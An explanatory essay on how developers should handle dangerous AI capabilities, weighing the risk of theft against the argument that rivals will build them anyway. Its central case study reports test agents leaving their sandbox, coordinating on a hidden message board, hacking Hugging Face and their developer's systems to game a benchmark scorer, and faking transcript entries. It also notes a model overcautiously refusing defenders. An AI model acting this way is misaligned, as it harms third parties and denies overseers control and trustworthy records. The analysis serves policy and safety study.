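# Dangerous AI Capabilities Without Constraints: Stolen Copies, Weapons, and the Argument That Rivals Will Build Them Anyway

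## What an unconstrained AI capability is, and the dispute over it

Some AI systems can find exploitable flaws in software or help design a pathogen. Skills like these, which could help someone cause mass harm, are called dangerous capabilities, and researchers and policymakers disagree about what developers should do once a model has one. One side argues that if such a model runs without limits, a criminal group will eventually steal it or buy a copy and use it to make weapons, so developers should constrain it or not build it. The other side argues that rivals will soon build the same thing anyway, so holding back prevents little and gives up an advantage.

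A third position is that access should be limited. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives access only to chosen users. It might start with a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, have the capability before its wider release.

### Weights, safeguards and ways of measuring risk

A model's capabilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, making R1 an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run without asking DeepSeek. Anthropic's Claude 4 was a hosted model, meaning that users sent requests to a server and never held the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*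 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, lists several grades of access. For example, some developers of hosted models also let customers fine-tune them, which means training them a little further for a special purpose.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. A developer can train a hosted chatbot to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent. If the chatbot answers anyway, a filter may block the answer, and staff who monitor usage may ban the account. Most of these safeguards stop working once a developer publishes the model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who runs the model can leave out the filters, and that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's trained refusals. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text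 models for that purpose. A developer also can't take back a published model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Distillation transfers part of a model's ability to another model without copying its weights. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For example, a company might send a hosted model a hundred thousand programming questions and train its own model on the answers.

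Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with only the other tools available. If 20 of 100 beginners solve a laboratory problem with a search engine, and 35 of 100 solve it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025 show why the baseline matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on questions about hands-on biology and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both open-weight models, did about as well as gpt-oss, so a person bent on misuse already had a near-equivalent substitute. That makes the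 score less alarming than it would be alone, but OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Every release also raises the baseline against which developers judge the next one, so many releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large total risk, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

### Which capabilities count as dangerous

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) condenses 74 earlier frameworks into 24 risks, one of which is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". As defined in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), this risk covers systems that "develop, access, or are provided with" capabilities that raise their potential for mass harm. The definition lists deception, weapons development and acquisition, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy,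 cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness (roughly, a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and self-proliferation.

The three verbs widen the category a good deal. A model may develop a skill in training, or gain one later when somebody connects it to specialist biology software or fine-tunes it on new material. An inspection of the model as it left the developer would miss the skills it gained later.

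The repository lists weapons and cyberattacks separately from dangerous capabilities. The first category covers harm that a person causes by deliberately using AI as a tool. Harm in the second can also come from a malfunction or from a misaligned system, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. The categories overlap, and an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The dispute over stolen copies concerns this overlap.

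Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even with practical countermeasures, the figure stayed above 10%. These figures are averages of opinion, as the study stresses, and there is no track record of such events to check them against. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest mean severity with "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. Such a race might follow if everyone acted on the argument that rivals will build these capabilities anyway.

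In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged dangerous capabilities or competitive dynamics as risks. The sample excluded several developers of the most capable models because they were not publicly listed.

### What "unconstrained" can mean

When writers on either side describe a model as running "without constraints", they can mean at least four things. The model may have no trained refusals, so it answers whatever anyone asks. It may run with nobody monitoring its use. It may have open network access, which lets it send messages, log in to services or attack other computers. Or it may control real tools, such as payment accounts, laboratory robots or a service that makes DNA to order.

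A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model and runs it on an offline computer has removed the first two constraints, but the model can still only produce text. An agent inside an AI company may keep its refusals but have network access and staff passwords. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones, but describes this as speculation because outsiders see so little of internal use.

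A developer can keep its model in a sandbox, which restricts what the model can reach, but someone who steals the weights can run the model in any environment they choose. A criminal who breaks into a customer's account gets much less, because the model still runs on the developer's servers with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place.

### Four decisions

Deciding whether to "hold back" a capability involves four separate decisions: whether to build it, whether to run it inside the company, whether to offer it to users, and whether to publish the model's weights.

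The first step is building the model. The argument from theft applies most directly here, because any model that has been trained can be stolen. The argument about rivals is also strongest at this step, because a developer that chooses not to build has nothing to study, sell or defend itself with when a competitor succeeds.

Running a model inside the company is a form of deployment. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) identifies insiders' misuse of a highly capable system, with no outside oversight, as a danger specific to this stage. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call on developers to plan for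 and report on the risks of internal use. Little is known about how companies decide to use a model internally, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that many have no governance process for that decision.

Offering the model to users exposes it to far more people, some of them malicious, but the developer keeps some control over it. The developer can start with a small group of users, check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model.

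Publishing the weights gives up all of that control but has benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model, people with little money can adapt it to minority languages or medical notes, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, so a level of ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too high in a published one.

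A reason against one of these steps may not apply to the others. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason not to publish them but doesn't count against hosting the model. Misuse by customers is a reason to screen customers, but it doesn't show that the developer should stop using the model for its own security work. The argument about rivals is similarly limited. It may justify building a capability to keep a lead, but it supports publishing the weights much less, because publishing gives rivals the capability too.

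### How a copy reaches a criminal group

A group that wants a dangerous capability has several ways to get one, and they differ in what the group ends up holding.

| Route | What the group obtains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A full copy, free of external safeguards | Nothing about the copy itself |
| An insider | A full copy, or private use of an internal model | Cut off the insider, but not recall a copy |
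| Stolen access | Use of a hosted model through someone else's account, keys or servers | Detect the misuse and close the account |
| Distillation | A different model with part of the original's ability | Block further requests, but not the new model |
| A rival's open release | A substitute that anyone can download | Nothing, and the rival cannot recall it either |

Theft would do the most damage per copy, because closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones and reputation, contracts and regulators don't restrain thieves. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that closed models lead by less than a year. Their review found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

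Better company security makes theft and insider leaks harder, and account checks make stolen access harder, but neither affects a rival's open release. People who fear misuse see any open release as one more way for criminals to get the capability, while those who fear falling behind see it as evidence that one developer's restraint protects very little.

### An older form of the argument

People had much the same dispute decades ago about a technology that did not yet exist. *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) described assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom and could copy themselves. Drexler expected automated engineering systems to out-design any human team, perhaps working a million times faster. He wanted to use that speed for defence, but he warned that nanotechnology and AI could also bring "the ultimate tools of destruction". He also warned that a dangerous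 replicator, a self-copying machine that spreads, would be far simpler to design than a system able to stop it.

Drexler thought theft was a harder problem than accidents, because preventing it meant contending with intelligent opponents. His remedy, which resembles today's proposals for limited access, was to give everyone limited assemblers that make only what their programs allow. Researchers would experiment in sealed laboratories that let information out but destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. With most needs met, fewer people would have a reason to steal an unlimited assembler or develop their own. The leading power could also destroy the records of how it built the first assemblers, though he judged that this would only delay others.

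He still rejected attempts to stop the research. He argued that if individuals abstain, others will continue the work, and if one country or alliance bans it, the most the ban can do is let a more repressive state take the lead. A worldwide ban would need inspectors who could detect software in a basement and an agreed stopping point, which he could not find in a field that advances by small, useful steps. He did see a use for selective delay. He thought the democracies should keep a lead large enough to let them be careful, and use the time to work on automated defences.

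In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argued against a ban on the research because attempts to block it would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups that would have built defences. They still backed a targeted ban on the most dangerous kinds of machine, following Freitas's proposal in 2000 for an immediate moratorium on experiments with self-copying devices that forage for their own materials. The moratorium would have allowed software simulations to continue.

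*Unbounding the Future*, a later book hosted online by the nanotechnology non-profit Foresight Institute, assumes that someone will eventually evade any regulation, and so treats rules chiefly as a way to gain time for defences. In one scenario from its chapter *Policy and Prospects*, Japan builds the first assembler and keeps the method secret. A French laboratory soon succeeds with a different design, the United States follows a year later, and an arms race begins. The essayist Michael Anissimov, in *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, wanted a central authority to approve every design that a desktop "nanofactory" could make. He thought it prudent to hold the technology back but doubted that anyone could do so once other companies and governments saw its power.

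Anissimov expected the knowledge for a nanofactory to exist by 2020. Nobody had built one by then, so there was no evidence about which side of the debate was right. Drexler's case for giving everyone limited assemblers assumed that ordinary users would lack the tools to reprogram them. That assumption fails for open-weight AI models, because users can remove the limits by fine-tuning, as Casper and colleagues explain. A developer that wants its limits to last therefore has to keep the weights private.

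## The case for constraints: a capable system will be stolen and misused

People who want developers to constrain dangerous capabilities often start from the fact that a model's weights are a file, and once somebody has copied a file, its owner can't get the copy back. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, and its sequel on falling prices give the fullest version of the argument. They argue that even a model no more skilled than a human expert would be dangerous, because some groups that tried to make weapons of mass destruction had money but failed for lack of expertise.

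The argument has five premises:

1. The skills that make a model useful for research and engineering are also weapon-design skills.
2. A copy of a model costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall it.
3. A thief has no reason to keep the developer's safeguards.
4. For some weapons, expertise is the main barrier, and a model can supply it.
5. A given level of capability gets cheaper to build and run each year.

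If all five hold, a single theft could permanently give weapon-design help to anyone who finds a copy, and more people could use it as prices fall. The author calls this "proliferation by default", meaning that it happens if governments do little to prevent it.

### How well the premises hold up

Medical researchers might want a model that can explain how a virus becomes more transmissible, and someone planning an epidemic would want the same model. AI companies improve their models' hacking skills so that customers can test their own defences, and criminals can use those skills to look for targets. A developer can therefore create a dangerous capability without working on weapons. The danger depends on how skilled the model is, and the essay sets no threshold.

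The file produced by training fits on a high-end thumb drive, however many billions of dollars the training cost. The sequel compares AI with cryptography, the science of secret codes. The US government held a near-monopoly on cryptography for about thirty years, while the machines it required were very expensive. It lost the monopoly after academics published their own methods and personal computers became fast enough to run them. The author thinks this turned out well because codes mainly protect people, but expects the spread of AI to help attackers more than defenders. The argument also depends on that expectation, although it isn't one of the five premises. But the author is unsure which side will win when AI systems attack and defend computer networks, and is confident of the attacker's advantage only against old, badly maintained systems.

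The claim about recall has a precedent. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool for Microsoft Windows that they had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had about a month's warning to prepare a patch, but Russian hackers still used the tool against Ukraine and caused more than $10 billion in damage. Patches can at least make a stolen attack tool less useful over time, but they can't do the same to a stolen model's knowledge of biology.

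The premise that theft removes a model's safeguards holds for stolen weights, which a thief can run without any of them, but not for stolen access, because the model stays on the developer's servers.

The argument depends most on the premise about expertise, because the other premises mostly concern how a capability spreads. If a group's real obstacles were materials, equipment or avoiding the police, a stolen model would be an expensive loss for its developer but wouldn't lead to many deaths. The author accepts that this is true of nuclear weapons, since enriching uranium takes heavy industry however good the advice is. The author thinks biological weapons are different, because a working laboratory is fairly cheap and the hard part is knowing what to do in it. The main evidence is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons failed despite its wealth. For chemical weapons,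 the author worries that a model could help a group evade controls that rely on monitoring known ingredients.

Cyberattacks require little besides expertise, so the premise is most secure for them. But the author considers them less immediately threatening than biological or chemical weapons, which could kill more people. For those weapons, the argument depends more heavily on disputed claims about laboratory work.

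As prices fall, more groups can afford to train a dangerous model, and more companies own one that somebody might steal. The sequel describes a hypothetical start-up in 2035 that trains an AI biologist for drug discovery. The start-up obeys the law and hires security consultants, but it doesn't want to spend months moving to an isolated data centre. Hackers trick an executive into giving up a password, copy the weights and sell them. After several more sales, one buyer publishes the model for anyone with a few powerful graphics cards. The story shows how the premises could combine, but not how often they would.

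Progress in efficiency also helps the largest developers, who can use the computing power they save to build stronger models. The author expects them to reach each dangerous capability first, leaving a period in which governments can see the danger and few others can afford it. The author wants governments to use that period to screen models before release, require strong security and control exports of AI hardware. In the longer term, the author favours an agreement between the United States and China to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading to others. The author thinks a proposal for the United States alone to give up building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) is probably a non-starter.

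### Existing and speculative weapons

*AI and Cheap Weapons* claims that AI would let more people make biological, chemical and cyber weapons, mostly of kinds that states or other groups have already built. It also covers weapons that nobody has built, which it describes as "necessarily speculative".

One is the autonomous drone swarm. Drones are already effective in the war in Ukraine, but most of those the essay discusses need human pilots or satellite guidance, and defenders can jam the signals. Software that let drones find moving targets by themselves would extend existing weapons. The essay's insect-sized drones, which would hide in a city by the million until someone activated them, are a much bigger step. The argument for them is that bumblebees fly, so a machine of that size must be physically possible. That doesn't show that anyone could manufacture one cheaply, or power it for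 long enough to matter.

Mirror life is another. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. Bacteria built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria. Adamala and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2024, recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. The concern has scientific support, but the claim that AI could make the work easy enough for a terrorist group is a forecast about systems with superhuman skill in biology.

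The essay also mentions antimatter bombs and particle beams that could disable nuclear warheads from the other side of the planet. Its last part discusses superintelligent AI that its makers can't control. The argument from theft doesn't depend on any of this. The author says that even readers who doubt superintelligence should want controls on models with strong biological, chemical or cyber skills, and the argument is easier to assess when it is limited to those skills.

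### OpenAI's test models attack Hugging Face

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so researchers have no known example of how a stolen model was used. The most relevant recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which had lowered its own models' safeguards. In July 2026 those models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

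OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw. The company uses such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. Filters that block hacking would hide what the models could do, so OpenAI ran them without the filters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the automated monitors that read models' reasoning in much of its other work weren't running on these tests either. The company relied on isolation. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task with software tools, was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no access to the open internet.

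Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on both models without removing all of them, and neither was a "helpful-only" version, one trained to comply with every request.

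The isolation had been failing for weeks. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on a shared internal service in May, and that by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. The people leading the response hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating when OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

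By the next day, agents had set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and went from a first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigation found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to hacking benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials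 on other platforms* (2026) reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other services, two of them with read-only access.

### Why the agents did it

Many ExploitGym tasks turned out to be impossible, because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

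Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they had read the benchmark's published description and expected the automated scorer to check how they had reached them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators had thought the agents wanted to steal solutions, and OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as a search for answers. METR's explanation rests on about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, which include the agents' reasoning but omit a small part of their activity. By either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to get around.

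Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. They reasoned that the research would be useful to the whole group, and they tended to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A few refused to take part.

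The agents also tried to falsify the record of their work. Wijk and colleagues found fake entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small and easy to spot. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and their reasoning didn't mention deceiving people. This is somewhat reassuring about motive, but fake entries could still mislead people investigating an incident, who depend on the same records.

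These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, though the investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

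### The intrusion into OpenAI, and what the case supports

The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out most of what the agents did inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a computer cluster that OpenAI used for research and reached credentials for its cloud services. Some of these agents ran on a second unreleased model, which used material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI writes that the agents potentially exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic. The Indian Express goes further, reporting that some internal data was exposed to the public internet. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products. It didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

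The incident supports the case for constraints because it shows that lowered safeguards can lead to real harm even when nobody steals the model, and that isolation can fail at a leading developer even after warnings. The safeguards that OpenAI had left off might have made a large difference. In later experiments, OpenAI found that giving the models the instructions and software setup it uses for ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own tests, though, and it had improved the monitors with hindsight. A developer also can't measure a model's full hacking ability with every safeguard on, so some tests will always depend on isolation.

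The case provides less evidence about stolen models. OpenAI reported no theft of weights from its own systems or from Hugging Face. METR could not confirm this independently because its investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach. Administrator access inside a developer's research systems is worrying for anyone guarding weights, but these agents started inside the company, and an outside thief would have to get in first.

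Neither investigation describes any work on a biological, chemical or other physical weapon. The agents did write software to attack a real company and then used it, which is close to what *AI and Cheap Weapons* means by a cyberweapon. The incident therefore gives some support to the idea that, in computing, general skill turns into attack skill. It provides no evidence about whether a model can get a small group through the practical work of making a pathogen.

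### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit alleges that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public at large. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

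The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of them by the time of the suit, IBTimes UK notes. One alleged escape came on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

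No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems breaking into places they shouldn't. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for constraints, because a failure that several developers share is harder to blame on one company's carelessness.

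The lawsuit concerns the decision to run a model inside the company before any release. A developer could lose the case even if nobody had stolen anything, and winning would not show how well the company protects its weights.

### How likely a theft is

The most serious objection to the argument from theft is that it shows a theft would be bad but not that one is likely. All five premises could be true even if nobody ever stole a dangerous model. To conclude that a capable system *will* be stolen, the argument's supporters need an estimate of how often thieves succeed. Neither essay gives one, though the sequel offers reasons to expect attempts: the weights are valuable, many employees need access to them, and criminals have robbed other companies that held valuable digital assets.

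The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose each of *n* developers has the same chance *p* of having its weights stolen in a year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With ten developers and five years, an annual chance of 2% gives a 64% chance of at least one theft, while an annual chance of 0.1% gives about 5%. Both rates are invented, and all five premises are compatible with either.

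For a theft to lead to harm, the copy must also reach a group that wants to kill many people, and the group must succeed with the model where it would otherwise have failed. If the chance of a theft is 64%, the chance that the copy reaches such a group is 10%, and the chance that the model then makes the difference is 5%, the overall probability is about 0.3%.

Supporters can reply that even this risk is too high. A 0.3% chance of an attack that kills ten million people means roughly 30,000 expected deaths, and nobody can undo the theft afterwards. This is a better argument than the claim that theft is certain, and it justifies spending a lot on security. But it attributes all the harm to the stolen copy, which is right only if the group couldn't have obtained a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to soon match the hacking ability its agents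 showed. The sequel also concedes that preventing theft only buys time if other people can build the same model.

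## The case against holding back: rivals will build it anyway

If other developers will soon have the same capability, a developer that withholds it gives up all the benefits of releasing it and may prevent little harm. People who say that "rivals will build it anyway" can be making any of four arguments. The first, the argument from replaceability, is that the harm will come whatever one developer does. The second is that a less careful rival will take the lead, the third is that defenders need whatever attackers will have, and the fourth is that restriction leaves power over AI with a few companies and governments. These arguments support different policies, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

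Most recent versions of this argument respond to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems. In June it released Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards, and within days the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models temporarily. By July, American officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

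### Replaceability

The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren makes this argument most plainly. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer. That means putting less effort into export bans and compulsory guardrails, and more into securing government and company networks.

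Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. The model did about as well on structured security tasks as two leading American models released only a month or two earlier, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos was alarming because of that skill, so the evaluation supports Uren's forecast less than it first seems to.

*Model Panic*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, has more direct evidence. It asks whether closing off one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. The Japanese developer Sakana AI reported that Fugu, a system that also coordinates several models, matched Mythos and Fable.

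These results show that models that look much weaker on their own can substitute for a stronger one. But Vidoc and Aisle were reproducing results that Anthropic had already announced, and it's easier to find a flaw when you know there is one. They are also professionals, and Uren himself says that open-weight models speed up experts' work but can't yet run a whole attack for somebody who simply asks.

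### Competition

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published on Interconnects the week Mythos was announced, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a country that bans open models will lose its influence over the technology, probably for good, because developers elsewhere will build the best ones. The R Street Institute makes the same argument about users, saying that developers in Nairobi or Jakarta will use Chinese models if American ones are hard to get or a government can switch them off. Its example is GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released the day after the American government's order against Anthropic. Anyone could download it, and it cost about a fifth as much as the leading American models.

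This version of the argument is mostly about market share. It matters for misuse only if the rival that gains users is less careful. There is some evidence of that, since within weeks hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip GLM 5.2's safety controls. But users could also strip the controls from an American open-weight model, so replacing Chinese open models with American ones would do more for American influence than for preventing misuse.

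AI companies make a different argument about competition, based on who builds the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He does want to slow it down. He thinks the risks depend on how developers build and govern AI, so it matters whether careful developers are among the leaders.

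### Defence

The signatories of the Nvidia letter argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities". The best example is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's test agents attacked in July. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* carries an account by Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's guardrails couldn't recognise that it was defending itself. It then switched to GLM 5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly". Fable 5's safeguards had hindered the defence against agents whose own safeguards were lowered.

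The case shows that security teams need a model that won't refuse them in an emergency. A developer could meet that need by approving such teams in advance, without publishing the model. The signatories still want open models, because these let many teams look for flaws and fix them, including teams no developer would have thought to approve.

But access to a model doesn't repair anything by itself. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that Mythos is very good at finding flaws but doesn't solve the problem of patching them, and that patching often can't keep up even with the flaws people already report. The argument from defence is also mainly about computers. The letter gives no example from biology, where defenders may need months to make and distribute a vaccine even if they have the same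 model as the attacker.

### Concentration

The Stimson Center essay is the fullest statement of the worry that limited releases and export controls concentrate power by letting a few companies and agencies decide who may use the strongest models and what answers they get. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like distillation attempts, without telling the user. Researchers objected, and two days later the company apologised and made the switch visible. The essay also warns that officials could use safety reviews to punish companies that displease them, since the new federal controls came soon after a public clash over military use of Anthropic's models.

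The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that two days before the Nvidia letter, more than 200 start-ups warned the US government that restrictions could create a monopoly among AI giants. Lambert thinks it is untenable for the security of essential international infrastructure to depend on one private company's judgement.

Holding back has its own danger, which must be weighed against the danger of misuse, but restriction may still be the lesser evil for a while. The Stimson essay allows that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for Mythos. It mainly criticizes the government's priorities. While American officials worked on limiting access, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the country's cybersecurity agency for 2027.

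The arguments from concentration and replaceability also conflict, because withholding a model gives its developer little power if anyone can match it within weeks. The Stimson essay relies on both, since it also predicts an open version of Mythos within a year. R Street's phrase about who can use a model "easily" suggests that both could be true, because restriction might shut out ordinary customers while determined attackers find a substitute. That would be a bad result, but neither essay has much evidence on whether it happens.

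### The signatories' interests

Many of the letter's first signatories would earn more if more people used open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Dell sells servers and Microsoft rents out computing power. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups. The letter also asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Keeping the two separate would help companies that train their models on the outputs of other models.

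OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Lambert's own Interconnects AI, but still not Anthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because it sells access to closed models and open ones undercut its prices. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026), one technology newsletter described the split as a fight over "who controls the AI economy".

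These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to look at what the letter omits. It acknowledges that developers can't control weights once they are released, but doesn't say whether some capabilities are too dangerous to publish. Most of the benefits it describes come from cheap models doing everyday work in factories, hospitals and classrooms, and it advises customers to reserve the most powerful models for the hardest problems. Restricting only the few most dangerous models would therefore preserve most of those benefits. It might be hard to keep the restriction that narrow, though, because models that get better at programming also tend to get better at hacking.

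### Rivals in company safety policies

The argument about rivals has entered the safety policies of three leading developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version it adopted in April 2025, covers the possibility that another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, on these conditions:

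- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done so.
- It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out hacking ability at the framework's highest level, "critical", in its upcoming model Astra.

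The conditions are real limits, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it looks. The rival's release has already increased the danger, so any risk OpenAI adds will seem small by comparison. The promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The clause can't start a race, because OpenAI has to wait for another developer to move first, but it can help spread one. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful company could lead all the others to reduce their safeguards to just above its own.

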